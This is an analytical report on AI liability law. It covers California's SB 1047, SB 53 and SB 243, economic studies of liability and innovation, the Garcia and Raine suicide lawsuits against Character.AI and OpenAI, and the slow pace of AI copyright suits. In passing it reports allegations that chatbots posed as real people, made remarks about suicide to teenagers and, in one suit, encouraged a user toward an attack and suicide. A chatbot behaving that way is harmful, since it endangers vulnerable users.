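Start-ups made a broader objection. Y Combinator, which funds and trains them, organised a letter in June arguing that responsibility for misuse should lie with the people who misuse a model, because developers can't predict every application. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded an AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in Fortune in August that liability for misuse would force developers to "pull back and act defensively". But the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig supported the bill in a joint letter and thought it remarkably light given the risks.

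OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener on 21 August (OpenAI, 2024). It warned that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave California "in search of greater opportunities elsewhere" (ANSA, 2024). OpenAI wanted federal rules instead, and according to a Reuters report in ThePrint it also complained of an uncertain legal environment. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticised any of the bill's provisions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), sent the next day, called the requirements premature and asked for a veto.

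Headlines presented the dispute over SB 1047 as one about innovation and gave little sign that it was also about who could sue. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says California's AI Safety Bill Will Hurt Innovation* (2024) and Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) both attributed the claim to OpenAI, but neither headline mentioned that the legislature had just removed most of the penalties for developers that had harmed nobody.

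### Which objections changed the bill

Wiener told the Los Angeles Times (2024) that the August amendments took account of Anthropic's concerns. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers of Large-Scale* (2024) also describes the new limits on penalties as a response to the technology industry. Several changes closely match particular requests.

| Objection | Who raised it | Result in August |
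|---|---|---|
| Penalties before any harm | Anthropic | Penalties for unsafe practices only after harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions available earlier |
| A new Frontier Model Division with wide discretion | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Division removed, with some of its powers moved to an existing agency |
| Safety certificates under penalty of perjury | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Replaced by an unsworn statement |
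| No minimum cost for covering a modified model | Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz | Covered only if the modification cost over $10 million |
| Courts should weigh the quality of a company's protocol | Anthropic | Adopted, as one factor among several |
| Only 72 hours to report a safety incident | Anthropic | Unchanged |

On 21 August, the day of OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It liked the link between liability and the quality of a company's protocol. Its remaining worries included the Attorney General's power to seek an injunction before any harm had occurred, which it called "a vector for overreach". The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the amendments in a letter to the speaker of the California Assembly but still found "substantial problems" with the bill's design.

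In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and warned that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also worried about curtailing innovation but didn't blame the liability clauses for that, so the veto is poor evidence that the argument about lawsuits persuaded him.

### How liability could chill innovation

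In theory, a careful company has little to fear from negligence law, but it can rely on this only if it knows what counts as reasonable care. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that AI safety had no standard measures, so neither auditors nor companies would know when they had done enough. It expected lawyers to tell companies to list every conceivable risk, which would protect the companies but reveal little about the danger.

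Dean Ball, a policy researcher, is most concerned about misuse by customers. If a customer used a model to commit fraud, judges and juries would decide afterwards what the developer should have done to stop it, and their verdicts would become the industry's standard of care. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that researchers don't fully understand how these systems work and that developers update them almost weekly. A jury might spend months examining the safeguards on a model that its developer had replaced years earlier. Ball would let developers volunteer for inspection by government-authorised private bodies. Developers that met a heightened standard would be protected from tort suits over customers' misuse.

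Juries already judge surgeons and car designers with the help of experts, and SB 1047 would have given courts a list of factors to consider. Ball's objection still has some force, because none of the factors was conclusive. A developer could have followed a good protocol exactly and still lost. Certification would remove that uncertainty, but if the certifier approved weak safeguards, the victims of misuse would bear the loss. A certified company would also have less reason to do more than the certifier required. Anthropic was willing to accept uncertainty about the verdict in return for the freedom to choose its own precautions, while Ball thinks companies need to know beforehand that their precautions are enough.

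Uncertainty hurts small companies more, because much of the expense is fixed. If legal advice, audits and insurance cost every developer $3 million a year, a company that earns $500 million a year from its model would pay, while one that earns $2 million would withdraw the model. SB 1047 was supposed to avoid this by covering only models that cost over $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz replied that even early-stage start-ups routinely spent more than that, but as evidence it cited the amounts start-ups had raised from investors, not the cost of training one model. Its argument about the bill's other threshold, the number of computing operations, was stronger, because the computing power used to train models was growing about fourfold a year and would push more models over the limit. However, a model had to exceed both thresholds, so the $100 million minimum would still have excluded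 cheaper ones.

Liability poses a further problem for developers of open-weight models, who publish the trained parameters so that anyone can download and modify the model. Ball notes that these developers often can't monitor how people use their models, and that a malicious user can frequently remove the safeguards with very little computing power. The developers also may not charge users, leaving them no revenue to pay claims. The final bill made some allowance for this by requiring developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but they would still have had to take reasonable care over how other people might modify the model.

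Fear of liability could also make companies keep useful products off the market. Andreessen Horowitz cited Apple and Meta, which had recently said they would withhold some AI features or models from the European Union. But Apple blamed competition law, and Meta blamed unpredictable regulators. Their decisions show that companies will withhold products over legal uncertainty, but not that fear of having to pay injured people has the same effect.

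Last, Andreessen Horowitz argued that Chinese companies were catching up and would benefit if American ones had to spend their time and money on lawyers. Foreign companies that sell products in California can be sued there too, so this argument is more convincing for free models released from abroad by companies with no American assets for a court to seize.

### When a company should hold back

Some withdrawals are desirable. Suppose an AI product earns its maker $5 million a year, is worth little more to its customers than they pay for it, and does $8 million of harm to people who never bought it. The maker will keep selling it unless it has to pay for the harm, in which case it will stop or look for a safer design. If a redesign costs $1 million a year and cuts the harm to $1 million, the company still earns $3 million after paying for the remaining harm, and other people suffer much less.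 Anthropic made the related point in its August letter that if liability depends partly on the quality of a company's protocol, developers have a reason to invest in the science of safety and not only in more powerful models.

So opponents of liability need to show that companies would abandon products whose benefits exceed their harms, not just that they would release less. Companies might abandon such products if juries award too much, if innocent companies have to spend heavily on their defence, or if most of the benefits go to people who don't pay the developer. Economists have studied how often this happens in older industries.

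### Evidence from other industries

Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore's *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993) used liability insurance data to compare American manufacturers' liability costs in the early 1980s with their research spending. Higher liability costs went with more research and more new products at low and moderate levels, but with less at very high levels. For a firm with average liability costs, the estimated effect was a 15 per cent increase in research spending as a share of sales, for example from 2 per cent to 2.3 per cent.

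The effect was stronger for research on products than for research on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that firms were designing safer products. But other differences between industries that face many suits and industries that face few might also explain the result, and research spending is a poor measure of how useful the results were. It's also unclear where AI developers would fall on the curve. Insurers in the 1980s had years of claims to use in pricing coverage for machinery and chemicals. Frontier models have no such record, and the possible losses are much larger, so their developers could be in the range where liability discourages research.

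In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo (2022) studied the companies that supplied plastics for medical implants and found a clear chilling effect on innovation. In the late 1980s, a small firm called Vitek sold jaw implants coated with Teflon from DuPont. The implants failed, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and patients sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of material for each implant. Suits over silicone breast implants added to suppliers' fears. DuPont generally won its cases, but defending them cost far more than it earned from implants. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling to makers of permanent implants.

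Galasso and Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after 1990, and found that implant patenting fell by about 36 per cent relative to the other devices. They found no significant change in the suppliers' own patenting of plastics, so the damage fell on the companies that depended on those suppliers. In 1998 Congress passed a law that shielded most suppliers of implant materials from these suits. Patents are an imperfect measure, because counting them doesn't distinguish missing implants that would have helped patients from those that would have failed like Vitek's.

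The finding probably applies best to AI companies in DuPont's position, such as a developer that gives away an open-weight model and earns nothing from the hospital software someone builds on it. If injured patients could sue that developer, it might well stop publishing models. A company that sells its own chatbot is more like Vitek, since the risky product is its main business and it can't stop selling it so easily. SB 1047 had features of both situations, because it covered companies at the centre of the industry but also required them to take reasonable care over modified copies of their models.

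An earlier study by the same economists, Galasso and Luo's *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), suggests that liability can also encourage innovation. Patenting of medical devices fell after states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, especially in fields where patients sued most often. One explanation is that doctors who fear lawsuits want safer equipment, so inventors have a reason to supply it. Businesses that use AI might likewise pay more for a safer model if they could be sued over its mistakes.

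Critics of liability often cite the light aircraft industry. American manufacturers shipped 17,811 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of lawsuits. In 1994 Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which generally barred suits against the manufacturer once a small plane was 18 years old. Cessna resumed production, and the industry's annual shipments rose to about 2,800 by 2000.

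Output roughly tripled, but this before-and-after comparison has no control group. The economy was booming in the late 1990s, and shipments never came close to their 1978 level. The Act also left manufacturers fully liable for new planes during their first 18 years. It removed claims over planes built decades earlier, many of which had passed through several owners.

*Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok, 2012) tests how the 18-year limit affected safety by comparing accident rates before and after planes reached the age at which owners lost the right to sue the manufacturer. Accidents became less likely, and pilots and owners behaved more cautiously, apparently because they could no longer count on compensation. This is an important exception to the idea that liability makes products safer, but it depends on the victims having control over the danger.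 A pilot can skip a flight in bad weather, but a power company's customers can do little about an AI-assisted attack on the grid.

Liability for old products matters less for most AI systems than for aircraft, because companies tend to retire their models within a few years. Open-weight models are again the exception, since copies can circulate long after the developer has retired the original. A time limit on claims might therefore suit open-weight models better than full immunity, though it would not address misuse in the first months after release.

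Together, the studies give little support to the claim that liability in itself chills innovation, but they suggest that it can when a company's possible losses are very large compared with what it earns from the product. That is a good reason to worry about liability's effect on open-weight developers, but a weaker reason to exempt the largest AI companies.

### What SB 53 kept

Wiener tried again with SB 53. It became law on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, according to *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk, along with reports on their models. Like SB 1047, it protects employees who report serious dangers, and only the Attorney General can sue for its civil penalties.

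SB 53 drops nearly everything else about liability. It has no general duty to take reasonable care against critical harms and no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The state can't use it to recover damages for a catastrophe. Penalties no longer rise with the cost of the model and are capped at $1 million per violation, a tenth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation involving a $100 million training run. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that, unlike SB 1047, the new bill did not require developers to be able to shut a model down. The committee also added a minimum annual revenue of $100 million to the definition of a large developer to spare start-ups, and the final law raised that minimum to $500 million.

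Some of the changes match what Anthropic had asked for in July 2024. Developers must report most safety incidents within 15 days, as Anthropic had proposed. They must report an imminent threat within 24 hours, according to a later analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The state can penalise a company for misrepresenting its safety plan or failing to follow it, even if nobody has been hurt, but the state doesn't dictate what the plan says. Anthropic endorsed the bill and praised it for using disclosure instead of the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates".

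In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic warned that disclosure alone would let companies publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval. It also wanted stronger incentives, and its first suggestion was greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 leaves that liability to ordinary negligence law. The published plans may still help people who sue for negligence, because they are evidence of what a company promised to do and how its precautions compared with its rivals'.

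## The suits over deaths after conversations with chatbots

Bereaved parents were suing AI companies under existing laws while California's legislators were cutting liability out of their AI safety bills. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the maker of the Character.AI chatbot app, in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Both boys died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, and both families allege that the company that made it was partly responsible. No court has decided whether either company was responsible.

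Lawsuits should work relatively well in these cases, for the same reasons that favoured Hale's claim over the chlorine gas, and also because the conversations survive as text. If suits don't make companies more careful here, they are unlikely to for harms that are larger or harder to trace.

### What the court decided in Garcia

Character.AI lets people chat with invented characters. According to Garcia's complaint, Sewell downloaded it in April 2023, became attached to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*, withdrew from his family and sent the chatbot his last messages in February 2024. Garcia alleges that the company designed its characters to pass for real people and aimed the app at minors. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had built an earlier chatbot model at Google.

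Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on the defendants' motions to dismiss in May 2025. In her order, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), she took Garcia's allegations as true, so she decided only which claims could go ahead.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service and so not subject to product liability claims. Conway distinguished the app's design from what its chatbots said. She held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", as opposed to "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia's complaints about design included the lack of age checks or any way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the human mannerisms that the company gave its characters. Her complaints about content included sexual conversations and remarks about suicide. On this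 reading, a parent could base a product claim on the company's failure to find out that a user was 14, but not on a cruel remark by the chatbot.

Design and content may be hard to separate at trial. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the app for distracting the driver. The app's content didn't matter in that case. In Garcia's case the words are central, and even a mannerism such as a fake stutter reaches the user as text. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". An appeal court might not accept that, since almost any harmful content reaches its reader through somebody's design choice.

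The defendants' other main argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim, because users have a right to receive the chatbots' output. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court once let a beer seller challenge a law against selling beer to young men. But she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage, and she left the question open. The defendants had compared their chatbots to video games and social media, which the Supreme Court has protected, without explaining how words strung together by a language model were similar.

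Commentators often went further than she did. One website ran the headline *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*, and the title of a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025), made the speech question sound settled. Critics of the order thought she should have protected the output. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, called it unfortunate that a chatbot's words might not count as speech. An earlier AEI article had found that past cases strongly supported the company's argument that courts dismiss suits blaming the media for a minor's suicide. If a later court agrees with the critics, claims about what a chatbot said will become much harder to win, but a claim about missing age checks might survive.

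Conway's ruling on negligence may matter more for other kinds of AI, because its reasoning isn't specific to suicide or chatbots. Florida law usually holds people responsible for another person's suicide only if they had custody of that person, and Garcia conceded that the defendants did not have physical custody of Sewell. Conway still found that the defendants owed a duty of care, because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that they could control.

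She also let Garcia continue against Google, which had allegedly supplied a component and helped in the company's wrongdoing, and dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Tech Justice Law Project's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), a statement by Garcia's lawyers, announced that the claims would go forward against the founders too. That ruling was provisional, because Conway allowed the founders to argue again after 90 days, once Garcia had gathered evidence, that a Florida court had no power over them.

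### A settlement, then a bankruptcy

In January 2026 Google and Character agreed to settle suits over several young users, including Garcia's, according to court filings reported in Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*. Miller (2026) noted in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety* that social media companies facing similar claims had chosen to fight and were weeks from a trial. Meta and YouTube lost such a trial in March. Character continued to face litigation, with Kentucky suing it on 8 January and the law firm Gibbs Mura (2026) filing a further suit in August.

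On 12 October 2026 Character filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating under court supervision while it deals with its debts. CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy* reports that Character had been losing $8 million to $9 million a month, and that it blamed legal expenses and the price of computing power and AI talent. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character's technology, which would cover less than three months of those losses. Character planned to sell the chatbot business by early December, or to close it if it found no buyer.

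The families may now struggle to collect. *Character.AI ist insolvent*, an article on the German site F-NEWS, cites Reuters in reporting that the five settlements agreed in January were still neither final nor paid in October. The families could end up on a long list of Character's creditors, but that wouldn't automatically affect their claims against Google.

In Shavell's model, a company's assets limit how much liability can deter it, and the Character case shows that this limit can matter for ordinary injuries as well as catastrophes. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Character announced a $2.7 billion licensing deal with Google, which also rehired Character's founders. Garcia alleged that the deal left behind "a shell of a company". If she was right, much of Character's value had left the company before any family sued, and a suit against Character alone could not have reached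 it. Conway's decision to keep Google in the case may therefore have helped the families more than her ruling that the app was a product.

The bankruptcy is weak evidence that lawsuits destroy AI companies. The Free Speech Center reported that defense lawyers had warned that denying chatbots speech protection could have a "chilling effect" on the industry. In CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, Character's chief executive listed legal troubles first when he blamed "legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But the company's revenue also didn't cover what it spent on computing power and staff.

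### Raine and the California cases

The Raines sued OpenAI in a San Francisco state court on 26 August 2025 for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that OpenAI already had technology to block users who asked for copyrighted material, and chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. If this is true, OpenAI was already using the kind of reasonable alternative design that a design defect claim often requires, which could be important at trial.

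OpenAI denies responsibility. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* quotes its response, as reported by NBC News. "To the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", OpenAI said, the harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. The claim that his use was unforeseeable looks weaker than the claim of misuse. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about making ChatGPT safer for people in distress, so by then it clearly expected such people to use it. The parties would have to argue about what it could have expected before Adam died that April.

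Other families filed similar suits in November, and their lawyers asked for one judge to handle them all together with the Raines' case. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines opposed it. The San Francisco Superior Court granted the request on 3 February 2026 in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order covering twelve suits. Coordination saves lawyers from questioning the same engineers twelve times and makes judges less likely to contradict one another. The order paused every case until a coordinating judge took over, and in the meantime nobody could file motions over discovery or challenge the complaints.

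In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported that there were 33 coordinated suits by 1 December. They were still pending, and fifteen months after Adam's parents sued, no court appears to have ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to his death.

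### Whether the suits changed the products

Both companies changed their chatbots while these cases were going on. The main dates are as follows.

| Date | Suits, hearings and laws | Product changes |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | | Character's app loses its rating as suitable from age 12 |
| October 2024 | Garcia sues | |
| December 2024 | | Character adds safety measures for teenagers |
| May 2025 | Conway lets most of Garcia's claims proceed | |
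| August 2025 | The Raines sue | OpenAI describes planned improvements to its crisis responses |
| September 2025 | More families sue Character, the Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry, and parents testify in the Senate | OpenAI announces age estimation and introduces parental controls |
| October 2025 | California enacts SB 243 | Character announces a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s |

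The timing of OpenAI's August post was probably not a coincidence, although a company can easily publish a list of intended improvements. Character's ban was a much bigger step. techyes' *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats* reports that the company immediately limited teenagers to two hours a day and planned to ban them from these chats entirely by 25 November. Character probably would not have given up a whole group of users without real pressure.

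But Character was under pressure from several directions, any of which could have led to its ban on its own. News' *Families sue AI firm after children's suicides* (2025) describes one September week in which parents testified to senators, families filed new suits in Colorado and New York, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with users under 18. The Federal Trade Commission was by then investigating seven companies, and SB 243 followed a month later.

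Meta's conduct can support either side. It was not a defendant in Garcia's case or the Raines', but it too announced that parents would be able to block their children's chats with AI characters, as Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune. Perhaps the suits frightened companies they did not name, which is how deterrence should work. Or perhaps Meta was responding to the Commission, which was investigating it as well. The age rating of Character's app changed after Sewell's death but before any suit.

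The suits also helped create some of the other pressure. Garcia was one of the parents who testified, and her written testimony (Garcia 2025) cites her complaint, the company's motion to dismiss and Conway's order. Later that month two senators introduced the AI LEAD Act, a federal bill on product liability for AI. So it makes little sense to give all the credit to either the suits or the politicians. The suits probably made some changes happen sooner, but better evidence would have to come from the companies' records of why they acted.

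It would also have to show that the changes worked. An age limit protects a 15-year-old only if the company can tell she is 15, and parental controls help only if parents turn them on.

A company might hesitate to make such changes if a jury could treat them as an admission of fault, so federal courts don't allow later safety measures as proof of negligence or a defect. California's courts apply the same rule to negligence claims but not to strict product liability claims, so the Raines may be able to tell a jury about OpenAI's parental controls. OpenAI still has a strong reason to fix the product, because another death after a warning would be much harder to defend.

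### What SB 243 took from the suits

The high-profile suits prompted new California bills on chatbots, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). The clearest example is SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on 13 October 2025. It covers companion chatbots, meaning systems that respond like a human and can sustain a relationship with a user over many conversations.

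Several of the law's rules closely follow Garcia's allegations. She said the characters insisted they were real people, and the law requires a clear notice that a chatbot is artificial wherever a reasonable person might be misled. She also complained about the chatbots' remarks on suicide, and the law requires any company offering a companion chatbot to have a published protocol for preventing such content and referring users to crisis services. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps against sexually explicit material and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break.

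SB 243 doesn't address some of the other allegations in the suits. It doesn't require companies to check ages, so a company that doesn't know a user is 14 is exempt from the duties that apply only to users it knows are minors. It also allows chatbots to have human mannerisms as long as the company discloses that they aren't human.

Unlike SB 1047 and SB 53, SB 243 includes a private right of action. Someone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. This would have simplified part of Garcia's case. She would have had to show that the company broke a specific rule and that the violation injured her, but not that an app is a product. Proving the injury would still have been difficult. The legislature also did not wait for the courts. The bill's sponsor introduced it in January 2025, three months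 after Garcia sued and before a judge had ruled on anything important in her case.

### What discovery can show and a settlement can hide

Outsiders can see what a chatbot says but not what the company behind it knew. Garcia's complaint gives an idea of what discovery might reveal. She alleges that Google refused to release the founders' earlier chatbot in 2021 because of the company's safety policies, and that Google employees had warned that people might read too much into such a system's output. Internal records confirming this could help convince a jury that the founders knew about the danger before launching their own app.

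Records can also help the defendant. Garcia alleged that Google had received Sewell's data, and Conway let that claim proceed while noting that discovery might show it was untrue.

A judge can make a company hand over information quickly if the need is urgent. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over an ex-boyfriend who, she said, had used ChatGPT to plan threats against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before. According to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, the judge ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers his chat logs by 17 April, eight days after she sued. Discovery will take far longer in the coordinated cases, where the lawyers expect to go through terabytes of data.

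Those logs went to the woman's lawyers, not to the public, which usually has to wait for a trial to see such evidence. Garcia's case won't go to trial if the settlement holds. Safety researchers have no way to tell whether her lawyers found anything in Character's files that would help other developers build safer chatbots.

A settlement can still make evidence public. When Minnesota settled with the tobacco industry in 1998, the companies agreed to put millions of pages of internal documents in a public archive, and researchers still use them. But Minnesota was suing on behalf of the public. A grieving family can reasonably prefer payment and privacy to another two years in court, even if the public would learn more from a trial.

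The settlement also made it unlikely that an appeal court would review Conway's order. FIRE, a free speech group that called her First Amendment analysis cursory, notes in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case. They usually have to wait until the case is over. So the order remains the view of one trial judge, which other judges may follow or ignore, and OpenAI could still argue in October 2026 that ChatGPT is not a product.

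Companies that face many suits can also choose which ones to settle. They can pay the families with the strongest evidence and take the weaker cases to an appeal court, which will then make law from the cases that suit the companies best. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like Conway's order in Garcia's case could offer plaintiffs "false hope". He also thought it possible that plaintiffs' lawyers would "overrun and extinguish the AI industry", and a settlement leaves both outcomes possible.

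### Press coverage and the objections

The press tended to treat the filing of suits as a turning point in itself. Slides from George Mason University (2026) credit a Politico writer with calling Garcia's case AI's "Big Tobacco Moment". After the February order, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) said that isolated complaints had become large-scale product litigation. In October, Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reviewed thirteen recent complaints, eight of them from state attorneys general. The growing number of suits is evidence that lawyers think they can win, but not that they are right.

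In March 2026, Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* presented the suits as a route to safety rules. A father had just sued Google, alleging that its Gemini chatbot encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. Google replied that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis hotline several times. Axios thought such cases might push Congress to pass federal standards or lead judges to set standards through their rulings. The two cases here give the headline little support. Neither Conway nor the San Francisco judges appear to have ordered any change to a chatbot, and the companies and the California legislature acted before any verdict.

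A common objection to these suits is that suicide rarely has a single cause. Garcia's complaint says that a therapist had diagnosed Sewell with anxiety and a mood disorder and, unaware of the app, had blamed social media. OpenAI could point to other possible causes for almost any user. The law doesn't require a chatbot to be the only cause, but the Raines will have to show that Adam would probably have lived if OpenAI had taken more care. They have better evidence than most families in such cases, because the chat logs record what he wrote and how ChatGPT answered.

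The suits are a much worse guide to how dangerous chatbots are in general. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. The plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordinated cases put ChatGPT's users at over 700 million a week in August 2025. At the worldwide rate, about 63,000 of those people would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect. Thirty-three lawsuits therefore can't show whether ChatGPT raises the risk, lowers it or does both for different people. A legislature writing rules for everyone needs to know the average effect, though a jury can decide what happened to Adam Raine without it.

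Also, nobody sues on behalf of the people a restriction harms. Under Altman's plan, a 17-year-old who wanted to talk about a friend's suicide would have to go elsewhere, and some teenagers have nowhere better to go. Supporters of restrictions can answer that the danger doesn't depend on a few unusual cases. Experts told Fortune (2026) that teenagers may have trouble understanding a chatbot's limits, and that human-like manners, long conversations and memory encourage users to form emotional bonds with it. That is a good reason for precautions aimed at minors, but data on how often such bonds do harm would make it stronger.

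People who worry about catastrophic risk complain instead that these cases deal with the wrong danger. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, told Axios that the suits could lead to rules requiring companies to test for specific harms before release. He conceded that such rules would be narrower than the testing some people want, but he hoped the cases would break "the taboo that AI must always be unregulated". The narrower scope matters because measures such as age limits and hotline referrals do nothing to stop an adult from using a model to design a pathogen.

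Some of the law could still apply to other AI risks. If releasing a chatbot creates a duty to control foreseeable risks, as Conway held, releasing a model that can help with a cyberattack might create one too. The coordinated suits also allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without reasonable safety testing, and a company that improved its testing in response might catch other problems.

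## Whether judges are too slow or too inexpert: the court record so far

By December 2026 neither Garcia's suit nor the Raines' had produced a finding on whether a chatbot contributed to a death. Critics of litigation say this is normal because courts take years to rule on a technology that changes every few months. They also argue that judges and juries don't understand the technology well enough to say how companies should build it. The copyright suits against AI companies are a good test of both objections, because many began earlier and judges have reached decisions in several.

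### The case against relying on courts

Wilf-Townsend (2026), a law professor at Georgetown, raises the objection about speed in *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI*. Some legal questions were obvious soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Wilf-Townsend points out, such as whether a company may train a model on copyrighted text without permission. By May 2026 copyright owners had filed 105 suits by one count, and the courts still hadn't settled that question. Some judges were still deciding which court should hear a case, and others had put off the main issue until after discovery.

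His main example is the New York Times' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which by then had over 1,300 docket entries (the numbered filings and orders in a case). In the first months of 2026, the case moved from entry 1,082, about Microsoft's chatbot logs, to entry 1,266, about the questioning of an expert. Anthropic's annualised revenue doubled to nearly $20 billion in the first three months of that year.

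Wilf-Townsend's more important claim is that delay affects who wins. While a case drags on, companies invest and customers come to depend on the product, so a ruling against the industry would do more damage each year. Most of these legal questions could reasonably go either way, and he expects judges to avoid the answer that would hurt the economy. He hopes the companies win on copyright, so he isn't objecting to the likely result. He also thinks delay can hurt AI companies, because a hospital may not adopt a useful AI tool while nobody knows who would be liable for its mistakes.

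He wants lawmakers to avoid schemes that rely on private lawsuits to establish the basic rules. He suggests agency rules, clear limits on liability, safe harbours (which protect a company that meets stated conditions) and outside auditors. He also wants judges to move faster, and thinks they have the tools to do so.

Free-market critics go further. In R Street's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) call courts an unreliable source of "iterative policy", meaning rules that people revise as they learn more. Courts rule only on disputes that someone brings and can afford to finish, and many disputes end in confidential settlements. It can also take years to work out who was at fault, because one company may train a model, another adapt it and a third put it into a product. By then, they argue, the technology has changed beyond recognition.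 They would rather have industry groups write and revise standards, and have courts enforce those standards instead of inventing them.

Some of Frazier and Thierer's evidence is weak. They say that 70 to 80 cents of every dollar spent on tort litigation goes to lawyers and administration. But in Bartz v. Anthropic, which produced the largest known copyright settlement in the United States, the judge gave the plaintiffs' lawyers just over $101 million of $1.5 billion, or about 7 per cent, according to The Indian Express's *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit*. That figure leaves out Anthropic's own legal costs, and the share lost to costs would probably be higher in a smaller case. Frazier and Thierer also cite tobacco as a warning against governing by lawsuit. But the Food and Drug Administration had no power over cigarettes until 2009, more than a decade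 after the industry's settlement with the states, so smokers had no faster regulator to turn to.

Chelle and Ahmad (2026), undergraduates at the University of Florida, view the courts more favorably in *AI Regulation Report*. They call case-by-case law "adaptive" because judges test old rules against new facts, though this creates uncertainty. The copyright suits give some idea of how long each test takes.

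### How long the copyright suits have taken

These suits depend on fair use, a rule that lets people copy protected work without permission in some circumstances. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026), which the newspaper's automated newsroom compiled from court papers, sets out the main decisions up to 5 November 2026. The table lists four of the cases, with the first ruling on fair use in each.

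| Case | Filed | First ruling on fair use | Time taken | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters v. Ross | May 2020 | September 2023: left for a jury | 40 months | Appeal court ruled against Ross on 29 September 2026 |
| Kadrey v. Meta | July 2023 | June 2025: for Meta | 23 months | Ruling covers only the thirteen authors who sued |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | December 2023 | None, though the judge ruled on motions to dismiss in April 2025 | Over 34 months | Awaiting a ruling on summary judgment as of 11 November |
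| Bartz v. Anthropic | August 2024 | June 2025: training fair, keeping pirated copies not | 10 months | Settled for $1.5 billion, with final approval on 20 July 2026 |

During the first eight months of the Times' suit, first place on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, back to OpenAI and then to Google. OpenAI released GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-5 between May 2024 and August 2025, and the court had still not ruled on whether training any of them on the Times' articles was lawful.

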